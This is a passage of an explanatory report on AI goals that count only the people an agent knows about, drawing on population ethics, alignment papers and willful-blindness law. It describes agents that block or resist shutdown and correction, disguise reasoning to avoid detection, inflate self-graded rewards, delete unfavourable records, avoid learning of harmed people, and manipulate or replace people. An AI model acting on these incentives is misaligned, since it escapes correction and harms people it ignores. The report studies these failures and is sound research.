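In Hudson's example, an agent must cross a square where it may receive a request to shut down, and it can detour to press a button that blocks such requests. If its designers penalise it for refusing requests, it presses the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it tries to trigger requests. After the transformation, it goes straight to its target and accepts any request. Hudson proves that the transformation works for nearly any goal without reducing performance before a request arrives, though the agent may still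 block changes if doing so has no downside. In experiments, the transformation produced the intended behaviour in gridworlds and, when applied through a prompt, made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown.

If each new name on the reservoir agent's list counted as a change to its goal, this transformation would remove the agent's reason to pay to stop a survey. The agent would also have no reason to pay for one, because it would score surveying as if its list would stay the same.

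Africa and Ting (2025) tested what happens when a model controls its own score in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and the grade was its reward. In another, the model also graded itself, but its reward depended on an external measure of accuracy.

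On summaries, the models' grades exceeded their measured accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grades determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't. More than half of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward accounted for the rest. Llama largely gave up on the tasks when it could set its own reward, but Mistral still got about 75 percent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The models could cheat simply by reporting a high number. To benefit from refusing a survey, an agent must foresee how the result would change its objective, which is considerably harder to learn by trial and error.

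## Theories in population ethics that count only some people

The reservoir agent discussed so far can change whom it counts but not who exists. Many real decisions affect both. Population ethics compares outcomes that contain different people, and several of its theories deliberately leave some people out. If an argument for leaving them out also applied to people the agent hasn't heard of, a known-only objective would have a principled defence.

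### How a choice affects who exists

*The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People* (Arrhenius, 2003) describes Derek Parfit's example of a choice between two medical programmes. One would test pregnant women for a condition that gives the child a handicap, and cure those who have it. The other would test women who plan to conceive for a condition that has the same effect but disappears within two months, and advise those who have it to wait. Either way, 1,000 fewer children would have the handicap. The pregnancy tests would help children who were going to exist anyway, but the advice to wait would lead to 1,000 different children, because a couple who conceive two months later do so with a different egg and sperm. Parfit thought the two programmes equally good, which is hard to accept for anyone who counts only people whose existence doesn't depend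 on the choice.

Large policies have the same effect on a larger scale, because they change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. If *Divert* led families downstream to put off having children, it would change which children they had, and perhaps how many.

### Total and average welfare

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism ranks them by average welfare per person. The two agree when the population size is fixed, but Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show how they can rank outcomes differently when it varies. Suppose there are 10 billion people with a welfare of 1 each, and an agent can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. On the total view, creating new people is better if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. On the average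 view it is never better, because no number of people at 1.5 can raise the average to 2.

The best-known objection to the total view is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which the Uehiro Centre's *How Important Is Population Ethics* (2014) sets out. For any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, the total view ranks some much larger population higher, even though its members have lives barely worth living. The average view avoids this but can rank creating miserable people above creating happy ones. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 100. Adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 90, while adding ten people at 50 lowers it to 75, so the average view ranks adding the miserable person higher. Eckersley cites problems like these in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* as a reason not to give AI systems either objective.

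The average view also makes a decision depend on people it doesn't affect. A new life at welfare level 5 raises the average if everyone else is at 4 and lowers it if they are at 6. The Uehiro Centre objects that learning that people in the distant past were miserable could therefore change whether it is good to have a child now. The total view is *separable*, meaning that an agent can ignore anyone who fares the same under every option. An agent that averages over the people it knows about has a worse version of the average view's problem, because it can change the average by choosing which records to open.

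### Three ways to restrict the list

The main restricted views differ over whom they count:

- *Presentism* counts people who are alive now.
- *Necessitarianism* counts people who exist at some time whatever the agent does.
- *Actualism* counts everyone who has existed, exists or will in fact exist.

Everyone alive now belongs to all three groups. A child whose parents decide to have her will belong only to the actualist's group, because she will exist, but only as a result of their choice.

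In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley traces many such views to two claims: one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for somebody, and existing can't be better for a person than not existing. John Broome defends the second claim by arguing that if existence were better for a woman, never existing would have been worse for her, but if she had never existed, there would have been "no her for it to be worse for". Pummer makes a related point in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, using the example of a button that would create Eve, who would have 60 happy years. If you don't press it, there is no "ghostly" Eve to complain.

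Presentism is appealing largely because many people think those who need help today should come before people who may never live. In Thornley's example, a donor with $4,500 can either save a child from malaria, which adds about 70 years of good life, or raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion lives of 70 years each, the second donation adds 700 years in expectation, but presentism would favour saving the child.

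But presentism also ignores people who will certainly exist. Arrhenius describes a country considering an energy policy that would make its present people slightly better off, but whose waste would make future people miserable. Without the policy, different people would live very good lives in the future. Arrhenius raises the case against a related view, but a presentist must also approve the policy, because presentism counts only the present people's small gain.

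Necessitarianism avoids one part of this problem because it counts future people who will exist whatever the agent does. It counts only people whose existence is settled because an act can make them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been, whereas it can only create the others. The theory fails when a choice determines who all the future people will be. *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius 2009) describes a case in which one option gives every future person a hellish life and the other gives excellent lives to the same number of different people. Present people fare equally well under both, so a necessitarian has no reason to prefer either.

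One repair is to count whoever would occupy a given position. Hare argued in 2007 that sometimes what matters is what would have happened to the person in your position, even if that person never exists. This resembles an agent keeping one entry for "the people downstream" without knowing who they are.

Another approach compares outcomes in pairs and counts only people who exist in both. Arrhenius shows that the resulting rankings can be cyclic. Suppose outcome P contains group 1 at welfare 10 and group 2 at 5, Q contains group 2 at 10 and group 3 at 5, and R contains group 3 at 10 and group 1 at 5. Only group 2 exists in both P and Q, and it does better in Q, so Q is better than P. By the same reasoning, R is better than Q, and P is better than R. A necessitarian can avoid the cycle by counting only people who exist in all three outcomes, but no group does, so nobody counts.

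Actualism has a different motive. Gustafsson (2024) explains in *The Need for Merely Possible People* that the philosopher W. V. Quine wanted to respect the interests of future people without admitting that there are any merely possible people. Parsons (2002), in *Axiological actualism*, ranks states of affairs solely by how good they are for actual people, and uses this ranking to explain why a possible person's welfare can be a reason against creating that person but never a reason in favour. The main objection to actualism is that its verdicts can depend on what the agent chooses.

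### A possible miserable child

In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Spencer considers whether to create Misery, a person who would have a miserable life, when the choice affects nobody else. The version below adds two parents, who would each have a welfare of 51 with the child and 50 without. The child would have a welfare of −30, and not existing counts as 0. These figures were chosen for this report.

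| View | People it counts | Have the child | Don't | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | Everyone in each outcome | 72 | 100 | Don't |
| Average | Everyone in each outcome | 24 | 50 | Don't |
| Presentism | The parents | 102 | 100 | Have the child |
| Necessitarianism | The parents | 102 | 100 | Have the child |
| Actualism, if they have the child | The parents and the child | 72 | 100 | Don't |
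| Actualism, if they don't | The parents | 102 | 100 | Have the child |

Presentism and necessitarianism recommend creating a miserable life for a total gain of 2. Many of their defenders would therefore count the bad lives of extra people but not the good ones. This asymmetry gives the right answer here, but Arrhenius objects that Broome's argument doesn't support it, because if non-existence would be worse for nobody, it would also be better for nobody. The asymmetry also makes no difference in a choice between future people with excellent lives and different future people with lives barely worth living.

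Actualism implies that whatever the parents do, they should have done the opposite. Without the parents' gain, as in Spencer's original case, the problem is milder, because creating Misery is wrong if you do it but would have been permissible if you don't. Broome finds it implausible that what you ought to do could depend on what you do, and Hare describes someone in the parents' position as "weakly fated" to act wrongly.

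This version is *strong actualism*, which evaluates every option by the welfare of the people who exist given what the agent actually chooses. *Weak actualism* evaluates each option by the welfare of the people who would exist if the agent chose it, and permits the option if no alternative would be better for those people. In Spencer's case, it forbids creating Misery whatever the agent does. But once the parents' gain is included, it forbids both options. Having the child gives the parents and child a total of 72, when not having the child would give 100, and not having the child gives the parents 100, when having the child would give them 102.

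Spencer keeps part of strong actualism and adds a condition called Stability. Under Stability, a fact can make an act permissible only if it would still hold after the agent performed the act. Misery's non-existence can't make it permissible to create her, because she would then exist. The condition still allows a choice to help make itself permissible. For example, if you don't create a happy person, nobody exists for whom your choice was worse.

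A similar condition wouldn't protect the people downstream. If the reservoir agent diverts without surveying, its list still contains only the townspeople, and for them diverting is worth 1,000, compared with 800 for surveying and then choosing the best act by the new list. If the agent does survey, surveying is the better choice by the list it ends up with, by an average of 800 to 250. A weak actualist rule for known people would therefore permit both plans. The end-read index is stricter because it compares scores taken over different lists, 1,000 and 800, and so requires the agent not to survey.

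The agent would be in the parents' position if the people it harmed made themselves known to it. Suppose the settlement exists and its people will write to the agent only if they lose their water. If the agent diverts the water, its list grows to 150 people, whose total welfare is −500 but would have been 600 if it had shared. If it shares, nobody writes, and the 100 people still on its list have a total welfare of 600 but would have had 1,000 if it had diverted.

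Gustafsson's further objection to actualism concerns a sequence of choices. You first decide whether to create Bob. If you don't, Alice has a welfare of 3. If you do, you then choose between giving Alice 2 and Bob 5, and giving Alice 4 and Bob 1. Once Bob exists, you would count both people and choose the first option, which has a total of 7 rather than 5. Suppose you foresee this and don't create Bob. Alice is then the only person who counts, and 3 is better for her than 2. But creating Bob and then favouring Alice would have given her 4, so your choices were worse for everyone you count. A moving-index agent makes the same mistake if it gives up some of the townspeople's welfare to stop a survey, because they would have done better if it had allowed the survey and diverted regardless.

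Roberts (2018) concludes in *Modal Ethics* that merely possible people have moral status too. The argument uses a case with three options: only Ann exists and has a welfare of 10, Ann has 11 and a second person has 1, or both have 5. Under both forms of actualism, choosing the first option is wrong because it denies Ann the extra unit. Neither form gives any weight to the fact that getting it for her would have meant creating someone at 1 who could have had 5. Spencer replies that intuitions about this case depend partly on equality, which is a separate issue.

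### Whether the arguments extend to unknown people

If the 50 people downstream exist, they are alive now and will have existed no matter what the agent does. Presentism, necessitarianism and actualism therefore all count them. An agent that holds one of these views but is unsure whether the settlement exists can weight the people there by their probability and share, as an all-affected agent does.

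The arguments for the restricted views mostly support the same conclusion. Broome's argument concerns comparisons between existing and not existing, so it doesn't undermine the complaint of the people downstream, who exist in both cases and are each 30 units worse off under *Divert* than under *Share*. In *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, Adler (2024) gives a person a claim in favour of an outcome if that person is better off in it, whether or not anyone has heard of them, so everyone downstream has a claim to *Share*. Adler also thinks that existence can be better or worse for someone than non-existence. This lets the theory count people whom other person-affecting views leave out, but it also means accepting the Repugnant Conclusion.

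Quine's motive doesn't apply to the settlement either. An agent may not know whether the people downstream are actual, but its doubt doesn't make them merely possible. If they don't exist, nobody suffers the harm, and a probability of 1/2 already accounts for that. *Against Person Affecting Views* (2009) proposes that actual reasons can arise only from things that actually exist. If the settlement exists, its people meet this condition as fully as the townspeople do.

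The strongest argument for presentism that also partly supports a known-only objective is the practical one behind Thornley's donation example. Under presentism, people don't have to make large sacrifices for a tiny chance of benefiting an enormous population, and the same is true of an agent with a known-only objective. In the reservoir example, an all-affected agent would share if the expected number of people downstream was more than about 13, so a one-in-a-million chance of a city of 14 million would be enough. It is reasonable to worry about an agent that gives up 400 units of the town's welfare for such a small chance. But this worry supports ignoring only minute probabilities, not people who are 50 or 89 percent likely to exist, and it applies whether or not anyone has looked for them.

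Restricting the list by knowledge also creates two difficulties that the other restrictions largely avoid. First, a known set can change without a birth, a death or any effect on anyone's welfare, for example because a letter is lost. Second, two agents can have different known sets at the same time. This could happen to two managers in the same office if only one of them opened the post, whereas any two people alive today share the same presentist list.

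### Two agents with different moral circles

Tarsney and Thomas examine a restriction that does vary between agents, in which each agent averages welfare only over its own causal future, the part of the world its acts could still affect. Average utilitarians might want this restriction because it excludes all the animals, past people and possible aliens that their choices can't affect. If this background population is counted and is large enough, adding someone is good only if that person's welfare exceeds the background average, and the gain grows with every such person added. Average utilitarianism then behaves much like a total view with a different zero point.

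Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the idea of making the world better. It is hard to see why improving your own future should make an act count as good if the act makes the world as a whole worse. It seems at least as hard to explain why improving the part of the world you have heard of should count in an act's favour.

Their second objection is an example with two agents, A and B, who hold the same theory and have the same perfect information. A chooses first and creates one person, with a welfare of either 0 or −1. The person at 0 would die before B chooses, so B would ignore them. The person at −1 would live later and count for both agents. B then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

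| | B creates three people at 5 | B creates one person at 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A creates the person at 0 | A's average 3.75, B's average 5 | A's average 3, B's average 6 |
| A creates the person at −1 | A's average 3.5, B's average 3.5 | A's average 2.5, B's average 2.5 |

1. If A creates the person at 0, B counts only the people it creates itself. One person at 6 gives a higher average than three at 5, so B chooses that, and A's average is (0 + 6)/2 = 3.
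2. If A creates the person at −1, B has to include that person. Three people at 5 now give (15 − 1)/4 = 3.5, while one person at 6 gives (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5, so B creates the three.
3. A foresees both responses and prefers 3.5 to 3, so A creates the person at −1.

Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5, which gives A 3.75 and B 5. Instead, A creates someone with a bad life to change B's average. Tarsney and Thomas infer that earlier agents of this kind will sacrifice some welfare to push important events into later agents' futures, so that the later agents' judgments agree more closely with their own. They leave the reader to decide how bad this conflict is for the theory.

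Influencing an agent that averages over the people it knows about is even easier, because A wouldn't have to create anyone. If B was about to create the person at 6, A could tell B about an existing person at −1, and B would create the three people at 5 instead. A could reverse the decision by hiding that person's record.

If both agents added up welfare instead of averaging it, their conflict would disappear. B would always prefer a total of 15 to a total of 6, whoever had lived before, and A would then choose 0 over −1. This works here because the only person B leaves out is someone it can no longer affect. If an agent's known set leaves out people it is about to harm, sums can produce conflict too.

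Suppose two managers each know only about their own town of 100 people. Each can take extra water, which gives everyone in the manager's own town +4 and everyone in the other town −6. Taking it adds 400 to a manager's own score whatever the other does, so both take it and everyone ends up at −2. If neither took it, everyone would be at 0. A manager who counted everyone affected would leave the water alone, because the other town would lose 600 and the manager's own town would gain only 400. Agents can have good reasons to care about different people, and the managers may owe their own towns some loyalty, but both do badly even if each is judged only by the welfare of their own town.

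Unlike A and B, the managers could settle their conflict by sharing what they know. If each read the other's register and then counted all 200 people, neither would take the water, and each town would be 200 units better off than if both had taken it. But if only one manager reads the other's register, that manager's town loses 400 units. So each would like the other to read their register, but neither has a reason to read first.

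## Incentives to create, remove or forget beneficiaries

When one manager reads the other's register, the manager's list grows by 100 people, although nobody is born, dies or becomes better off. An agent can change its list by changing who exists, whom it knows about or whom it remembers. An all-affected objective responds only to changes in who exists. An end-read objective responds to all three kinds of change, and may give the same score whether a person dies or the agent loses their file.

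### How each new name changes the score

Suppose the reservoir agent shares the water, so each of the 100 townspeople has a welfare of +6. It then learns of 50 people in another valley, whose welfare it can't affect. The figures in this section are the author's own unless a source is cited.

| What the agent knows | Known total | Known average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the town | 600 | 6 |
| The town and 50 people at +8 | 1,000 | 6.67 |
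| The town and 50 people at +5 | 850 | 5.67 |
| The town and 50 people at −5 | 350 | 2.33 |

Nobody's life differs between knowing and not knowing. In general, adding a person with welfare *w* to a list of *n* people whose average is *a* changes the total by *w* and the average by (*w* − *a*)/(*n* + 1). Removing someone changes the total by −*w* and the average by (*a* − *w*)/(*n* − 1). The signs of these changes show what an end-read agent wants to do about each person:

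| Person's welfare | Agent that adds | Agent that averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 6 | Find, create, keep | Find, create, keep |
| Between 0 and 6 | Find, create, keep | Avoid, don't create, drop |
| Below 0 | Avoid, don't create, drop | Avoid, don't create, drop |

The incentives to create people are the same as in the total and average views in population ethics, but the incentives to find and drop them are new. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that the other valley holds 50 people at +5. An agent that adds up the welfare of the people it knows about would sacrifice up to 125 units of the town's welfare for a survey that can't help anyone. An all-affected agent would sacrifice nothing, because it already weights those people's welfare by the probability that they exist. If the 50 people would instead be at −5, the agent that adds would sacrifice up to 125 units to prevent the survey,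 and an agent that averages would sacrifice up to about 183.

An agent that averages would also rather learn of one person at −10, which lowers its average to 5.84, than of 50 people at +5. On the average view, creating a miserable person can be better than creating several happy ones, a result Eckersley lists as the Sadistic Conclusion. This example shows that the same is true of finding people.

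The agent may avoid finding people even when it could help them. Suppose the 50 people are at −5, and sending them medicine would raise each of them to −1 but lower the town's total welfare by 50. Counting everyone, total welfare would rise by 150. But an agent that adds up the welfare of the people it knows about would score 600 − 50 − 50 = 500 if it found them and sent the medicine, compared with 600 if it never found them. If the medicine raised them to +3 instead, this agent would score 700 and would have an incentive to find them. An agent that averages would score 4.67, compared with 6 if it never found them, so it would still avoid them.

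These results depend on which welfare level is set as zero. Adding 10 to everyone's welfare changes no decision when the list of known individuals is fixed. But if the list can grow, the same change moves an unknown person from −5 to +5, which gives an agent that maximizes total welfare a reason to find them.

An agent that maximizes the average welfare of the people it knows about can keep raising that average by losing the records of people below it. Suppose 40 townspeople have a welfare of 4, 20 have 6 and 40 have 8, so the average is 6. If the agent loses the records of everyone at 4, the average rises to 7.33, and the people at 6 are now below it. Losing their records too raises the average to 8 and leaves the agent counting only the 40 people who were best off.

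A fixed-index agent has none of these incentives to find or drop people. A moving-index agent judges everything by today's list, so it gets no credit for adding names but wants to protect the ones it has. Suppose it already knows about the people downstream and a fire destroys its records of them. Its successor will then divert the water, leaving the 150 people it counts today with −500 units instead of 600. The agent would therefore give up as much as 1,100 units to keep the records safe, out of the same motive that leads it to intercept a letter.

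### Keeping the dead and the forgotten on the list

Suppose each townsperson has a welfare of +3 in both spring and autumn, except for one who falls ill, has −2 in spring and will recover to +1 in autumn. An end-read agent's score depends on whether people stay on the list after they die or the agent forgets them.

| What happens after spring | Known total | Known average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patient recovers | 593 | 5.93 |
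| The patient dies and leaves the list | 594 | 6 |
| The agent loses the patient's file, and the patient leaves the list | 594 | 6 |
| The patient dies but stays on the list | 592 | 5.92 |
| The agent loses the file, but the patient stays on the list | 593 | 5.93 |

If the agent's list excludes the dead, the agent gains when a patient dies after a bad spring, even though the patient would have recovered, because the death also removes the bad spring from the score. If the dead stay on the list, the death lowers the score, and losing the patient's file doesn't change it.

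To keep forgotten people on the list, designers need a record that the agent can't edit, or a rule like those courts apply to trustees who forget a beneficiary they once knew about. But permanent records make learning riskier for the agent. In the original reservoir example, an end-read agent that can delete what it learns has no reason to refuse the survey. If it finds the settlement, it can delete the result, divert the water and score 1,000, the same as it would have scored without the survey. If it can't delete anything, the survey is again worth −200.

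Deletion also lets an agent keep only the favorable findings of a survey. Suppose the other valley certainly holds 50 people, who are equally likely to be at +5 or −5, and the agent doesn't count them until it has surveyed the valley. With permanent records, a survey leaves the expected total at 600. If the agent can delete the records of people at −5, the expected total rises to 725.

### Replacing people with others who are easier to satisfy

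In 2007 a member of Felicifia, an online utilitarian forum, pointed out that if the aim is to make people's preferences and the universe match, changing the preferences might be much easier than changing the universe. Dai starts from this remark in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, which describes an AI that replaces everyone. Such an AI might instead persuade people to be content with the world as it is.

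Suppose the water that now gives each of 100 townspeople +6 would give +9 each to 100 people with modest wants. If the dead are no longer counted, replacing the townspeople raises the total from 600 to 900. In Dai's version the dead still count, because the AI counts everyone who exists at any time. If being killed leaves each of the townspeople at −20, the AI needs at least 289 replacements to raise the total, or 867 to raise the average. An AI that can easily create people could still make that many. A known-only agent might not need to kill or create anyone. It could lose the town's register and find another town whose people are already at +9.

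Hal Finney commented that persuasion might not be so bad, because people are probably hard to persuade and have long been advised to learn to enjoy life as it is. Dai replied that if persuasion has limits, the AI would alter people physically. He also imagined an AI that isn't clever enough to persuade anyone and builds a better AI to advise it. The new AI makes the old one perfectly satisfied with the world, and both shut down.

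### Freezing the list

If the AI instead counts only the people alive at each decision, Dai expects it to freeze its list at once, as a moving-index agent would like to do. Whether an agent would do this depends on how it plans. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes three types:

| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Utility function it expects to guide its later actions | Attitude to changes in its goal |
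| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | Seeks them |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | Resists them |

A hedonistic agent does best by giving itself a utility function that assigns the highest score to everything. The paper's example is a chess program that uses a bug in its text interface to set its own utility to 1. The end-read agent is similar because it scores itself by a list it can influence. Dai's AI is realistic, so it resists changes and freezes the list, which an ignorant agent wouldn't do.

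*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same distinction to a small simulated world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects the function. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if it will control all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, and gathers diamonds.

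A reservoir agent of this more naive kind would divert in spring, leave the summer letter alone and share in autumn. Dai's conclusion is therefore correct for an AI that takes its own future changes into account, but designers can build one that doesn't. The naive agent still has no reason to look for the people downstream, and it won't protect its list from accidents. The paper suggests that some versions of the learning algorithm SARSA may naturally produce agents that anticipate changes in their goals, while Q-learning may produce agents that ignore them.

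The paper's claim that a foresighted agent will want only to preserve its reward function assumes that the function carries no information about how the world will behave. A known set does, because a name in it is evidence that someone exists. The reservoir agent might want to know how much water the settlement draws from the river but not that 50 people live there. It would then prefer a summary of the letter that left the people out.

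### Objections to Dai's argument

Several commenters on Dai's post saw nothing wrong with a frozen list. People alive today care about their descendants, and some care about animals, so an AI that served only today's people would also serve others as much as today's people wanted. Even slight concern might be enough. Each townsperson loses 4 units by sharing, and the people downstream are saved 1,500, so a townsperson who knew about them would favour sharing if they gave a stranger's welfare more than 1/375 of the weight of their own. This reply is strong for future generations, whom everyone expects to exist, but much weaker for people whom nobody on the list has heard of.

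One commenter comes close to defending an objective that counts only known individuals, arguing that an AI can't find out what dead or merely possible people want, so it should give more weight to living people, whose preferences it can learn. Uncertainty about what people want makes it harder to benefit them, but an expected-value calculation already accounts for this. Giving dead and possible people less weight as well would count the same uncertainty twice.

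The economist Robin Hanson objected to drawing any line. He warned that designers who leave out possible creatures may then leave out future ones, then animals, and eventually everyone except their friends on the project. Another commenter replied that counting every possible preference equally gives no guidance, because each preference has an exact opposite that cancels it. Hanson answered that existing creatures could break the tie through their preferences about whom to create. On his approach, which he calls "dealism", people get weight because they have something to offer or because someone who has something to offer cares about them, so people downstream whom nobody has heard of would get very little.

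Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI judge each decision only by its effect on people's current preferences, with a large penalty for deaths. A commenter asked what would happen if the AI saved a dying patient by freezing them. The frozen patient would have no current preferences, so the AI could ignore the patient from then on. Another commenter pointed out that the AI could still rewrite itself to keep using today's preferences. Armstrong conceded that his proposal didn't work as he had hoped.

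A further comment was that one person's preferences can change as drastically as a population's, as when someone becomes addicted to heroin, so a fixed list of people doesn't guarantee a fixed objective. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at +100. If the AI scores each moment by Bob's preferences at the time, it converts him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. If it always uses his initial preferences, it leaves him alone, but it would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started out as one. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compare eight objectives and find that each either risks encouraging unwanted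 influence or is too cautious to be practical.

### Hibbard's fixed list of people

Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, tries to remove the motives for both replacing people and altering them. One agent observes the world and learns a model of it, including a model of each person, but takes no actions of its own. A second agent then acts, and scores possible futures as follows:

1. The designers list every human alive when the second agent starts.
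2. The agent lets a simulated version of each person, as they are at that date, explore a simulation of the future.
3. Each simulated person rates that future from 0 to 1.
4. The agent averages the ratings, using a curve that gives more credit for raising low ratings than high ones.

People rate the future by their current preferences, so the agent gains nothing by making them easier to please later. Creating contented newcomers doesn't help either, because only people already on the agent's list do the rating. Outsiders get some protection, since a townsperson exploring the simulation might find their settlement in ruins and rate that future lower. This only works if the agent's model includes the settlement and the townsperson looks there.

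In that paper, Hibbard left open whether the agent should update its list. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that the agent must regularly relearn people's values, because few people today would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world. He suggests that the list's existing members could decide by consensus whom to count as human, including whether to count beings that people create by new means.

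Hibbard also gives dead members a rating of 0, which stops the agent from raising the average by killing dissatisfied members. Suppose nine members would rate a future at 0.8 and one would rate it at 0.1. Ignoring the curve, the average is 0.73. Removing dead members from the list would raise the average to 0.8 when the dissatisfied member died. Counting the dead member as 0 lowers it to 0.72 instead. Hibbard's rule wouldn't work for an agent that maximised the lowest rating, because once somebody had died, the lowest rating would stay at 0 whatever the agent did. Removing the dead would again give the agent a motive to kill the least satisfied person.

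Updating the list brings back Dai's problem, because an agent that scores the future by today's ratings has a reason to delete the part of its program that will update them. Hibbard proposes an agent that learns from its own history how well each type of action has turned out, using the ratings of people as they were just before each action. The updates become part of what the agent learns to predict, so they no longer conflict with its goal. Hibbard recognises that this agent would again have an incentive to make people easier to please, so he adds a filter that compares people's ratings of the same events before and after an action. If the ratings rise because the people have changed, the action scores 0.

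For example, suppose ten members rate some events at 0.5. The agent creates ten contented people, the members admit them, and the newcomers rate the same events at 0.9. This raises the average to 0.7, so the filter gives the act of creating them a score of 0. But the filter could also reject a school that taught people to enjoy music, or a survey that found contented strangers whom the members then admitted, which would give the agent a reason not to look for such people. The strictest version of the filter disqualifies an action if the average rises at any later time, while looser versions combine the changes over time. Hibbard offers no proof that the agent will keep to its design as it evolves.

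Letting members choose new members also gives them reasons to keep people out. If the 100 townspeople admit the 50 people downstream, each townsperson's weight in the average falls from 1/100 to 1/150, and the agent may switch from diverting to sharing, which would leave each townsperson 4 units worse off. If consensus requires unanimity, a single member can block the admission. Members can't admit people they have never heard of, so an agent that controls what they learn can influence whom they admit. If people know in advance when the designers will draw up the list, a group could try to increase its numbers before then.

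Replying to Dai, Christian Szegedy similarly suggested that existing moral agents, and never the AI, should decide what new ones to create. This would restrict replacement, but it wouldn't help the people downstream, who already exist and need someone on the list to find out about them.

### When concern grows with contact

A toy model from an online forum replaces the list with degrees of concern, based on how much people interact. It calculates how much a person, Alice, cares about everyone else:

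- Alice's affinity to Bob is the sum of the weights of all their past interactions, with each one multiplied by α for every period that has passed since. α lies between 0 and 1, so old meetings count less.
- The social distance between two people is the length of the shortest chain of acquaintances between them. Each link has a length of affinity^(−β), so close friends are a short distance apart.
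- Alice's reward in each period is the sum of everyone's welfare, each multiplied by λ^distance, where λ is less than 1.

Alice's utility adds up these rewards over time, giving less weight to later periods. If λ is small enough, each reward stays finite even with infinitely many people, which avoids some of the paradoxes of population ethics. The model also gives some weight to strangers, through friends of friends. People who have died can still connect the living, though the influence of the dead fades.

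The model plausibly describes whom people care about, but if Alice maximises it, she has a reason to choose her friends by how happy they are. Suppose α and λ are both 0.5, β is 1 and each meeting has a weight of 1. If Alice sees Bob every period, her affinity to him is 2, his distance is 0.5 and his welfare has a weight of about 0.71. While his welfare is +6, it adds about 4.2 to her reward. If he falls ill and his welfare drops to −6, it subtracts the same amount. If she then stops visiting, the weight on his welfare falls to about 0.06 after three periods, and it subtracts less than 0.4. She could increase her reward by abandoning him, even if her visits would have done him some good.

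Meeting someone also brings the people they know closer to the agent. Suppose Alice could meet Dana, a doctor at +6 who would be at distance 1 from her. Dana has 50 patients at −5, each at distance 1 from Dana. Dana would add 3 to Alice's reward, but the patients, at distance 2 from Alice, would subtract 62.5. Even if Alice could raise every patient to −1, meeting Dana would lower her reward by 9.5, so she has an incentive never to meet Dana.

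These incentives arise because the model scores each period by how much Alice will care about people then. If she judged the future by her present concern for Bob, she would visit him, because letting the friendship fade wouldn't make his illness matter less to her now. But if she gave the patients no weight today, she would still have no reason to meet Dana.

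## Willful blindness in criminal and civil law

Alice can avoid caring about Dana's patients by never meeting Dana. Criminal law can create a similar incentive not to find out, because many offences require that the defendant acted knowingly. Suppose a stranger offers a driver $100 to take a car across a border, and the car contains drugs with probability *p*. If courts convict only drivers who know about the drugs, a driver who doesn't look can always take the job and keep the money. A driver who looks and finds drugs will turn the job down, because taking it would risk prison. Looking therefore costs $100 × *p* on average, much as an end-read reservoir agent loses 400*p* by doing the survey. In both cases the value of an act depends on what the agent has learned, a possibility that Good's theorem excludes by assumption.

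Courts responded with the doctrine of *willful blindness*, which treats some people who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they had known it. It is a form of *imputed knowledge*, knowledge that a rule attributes to someone whether or not they have it.

### From the innkeeper's back room to *Jewell*

The doctrine emerged in England around the 1860s. In a classic example, an innkeeper who believes guests are gambling in his back room arranges never to go in. American judges soon took up the idea, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). In 1882 a trial judge in New Jersey told a jury that it was a "great misapprehension" to think people could close their eyes to every source of information and then plead ignorance. In 1899 the Supreme Court considered a law against willfully certifying cheques the customer's account couldn't cover. It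 said a bank officer broke this law if he purposely avoided finding out whether the customer had the money.

The best-known American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jewell drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He said a stranger had offered him $100 in a Tijuana bar to make the trip. Jewell's friend refused to drive the car because the offer "didn't sound right". Jewell checked the glove box, the trunk and under the front seat. He noticed an empty space in the trunk but didn't investigate it. According to a federal agent, Jewell thought there was probably something illegal in the car, but assumed that if he couldn't find it, border officials wouldn't either.

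The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he wasn't actually aware of the marijuana, provided that his ignorance resulted entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The appeals court upheld the conviction. It argued that if the law required positive knowledge, deliberate ignorance would become a defence, and drug traffickers "would make the most of it". Jurors could sometimes infer that a courier knew. But many couriers could truthfully say that they didn't, and a jury could then convict them only by misjudging their honesty or disregarding the law.

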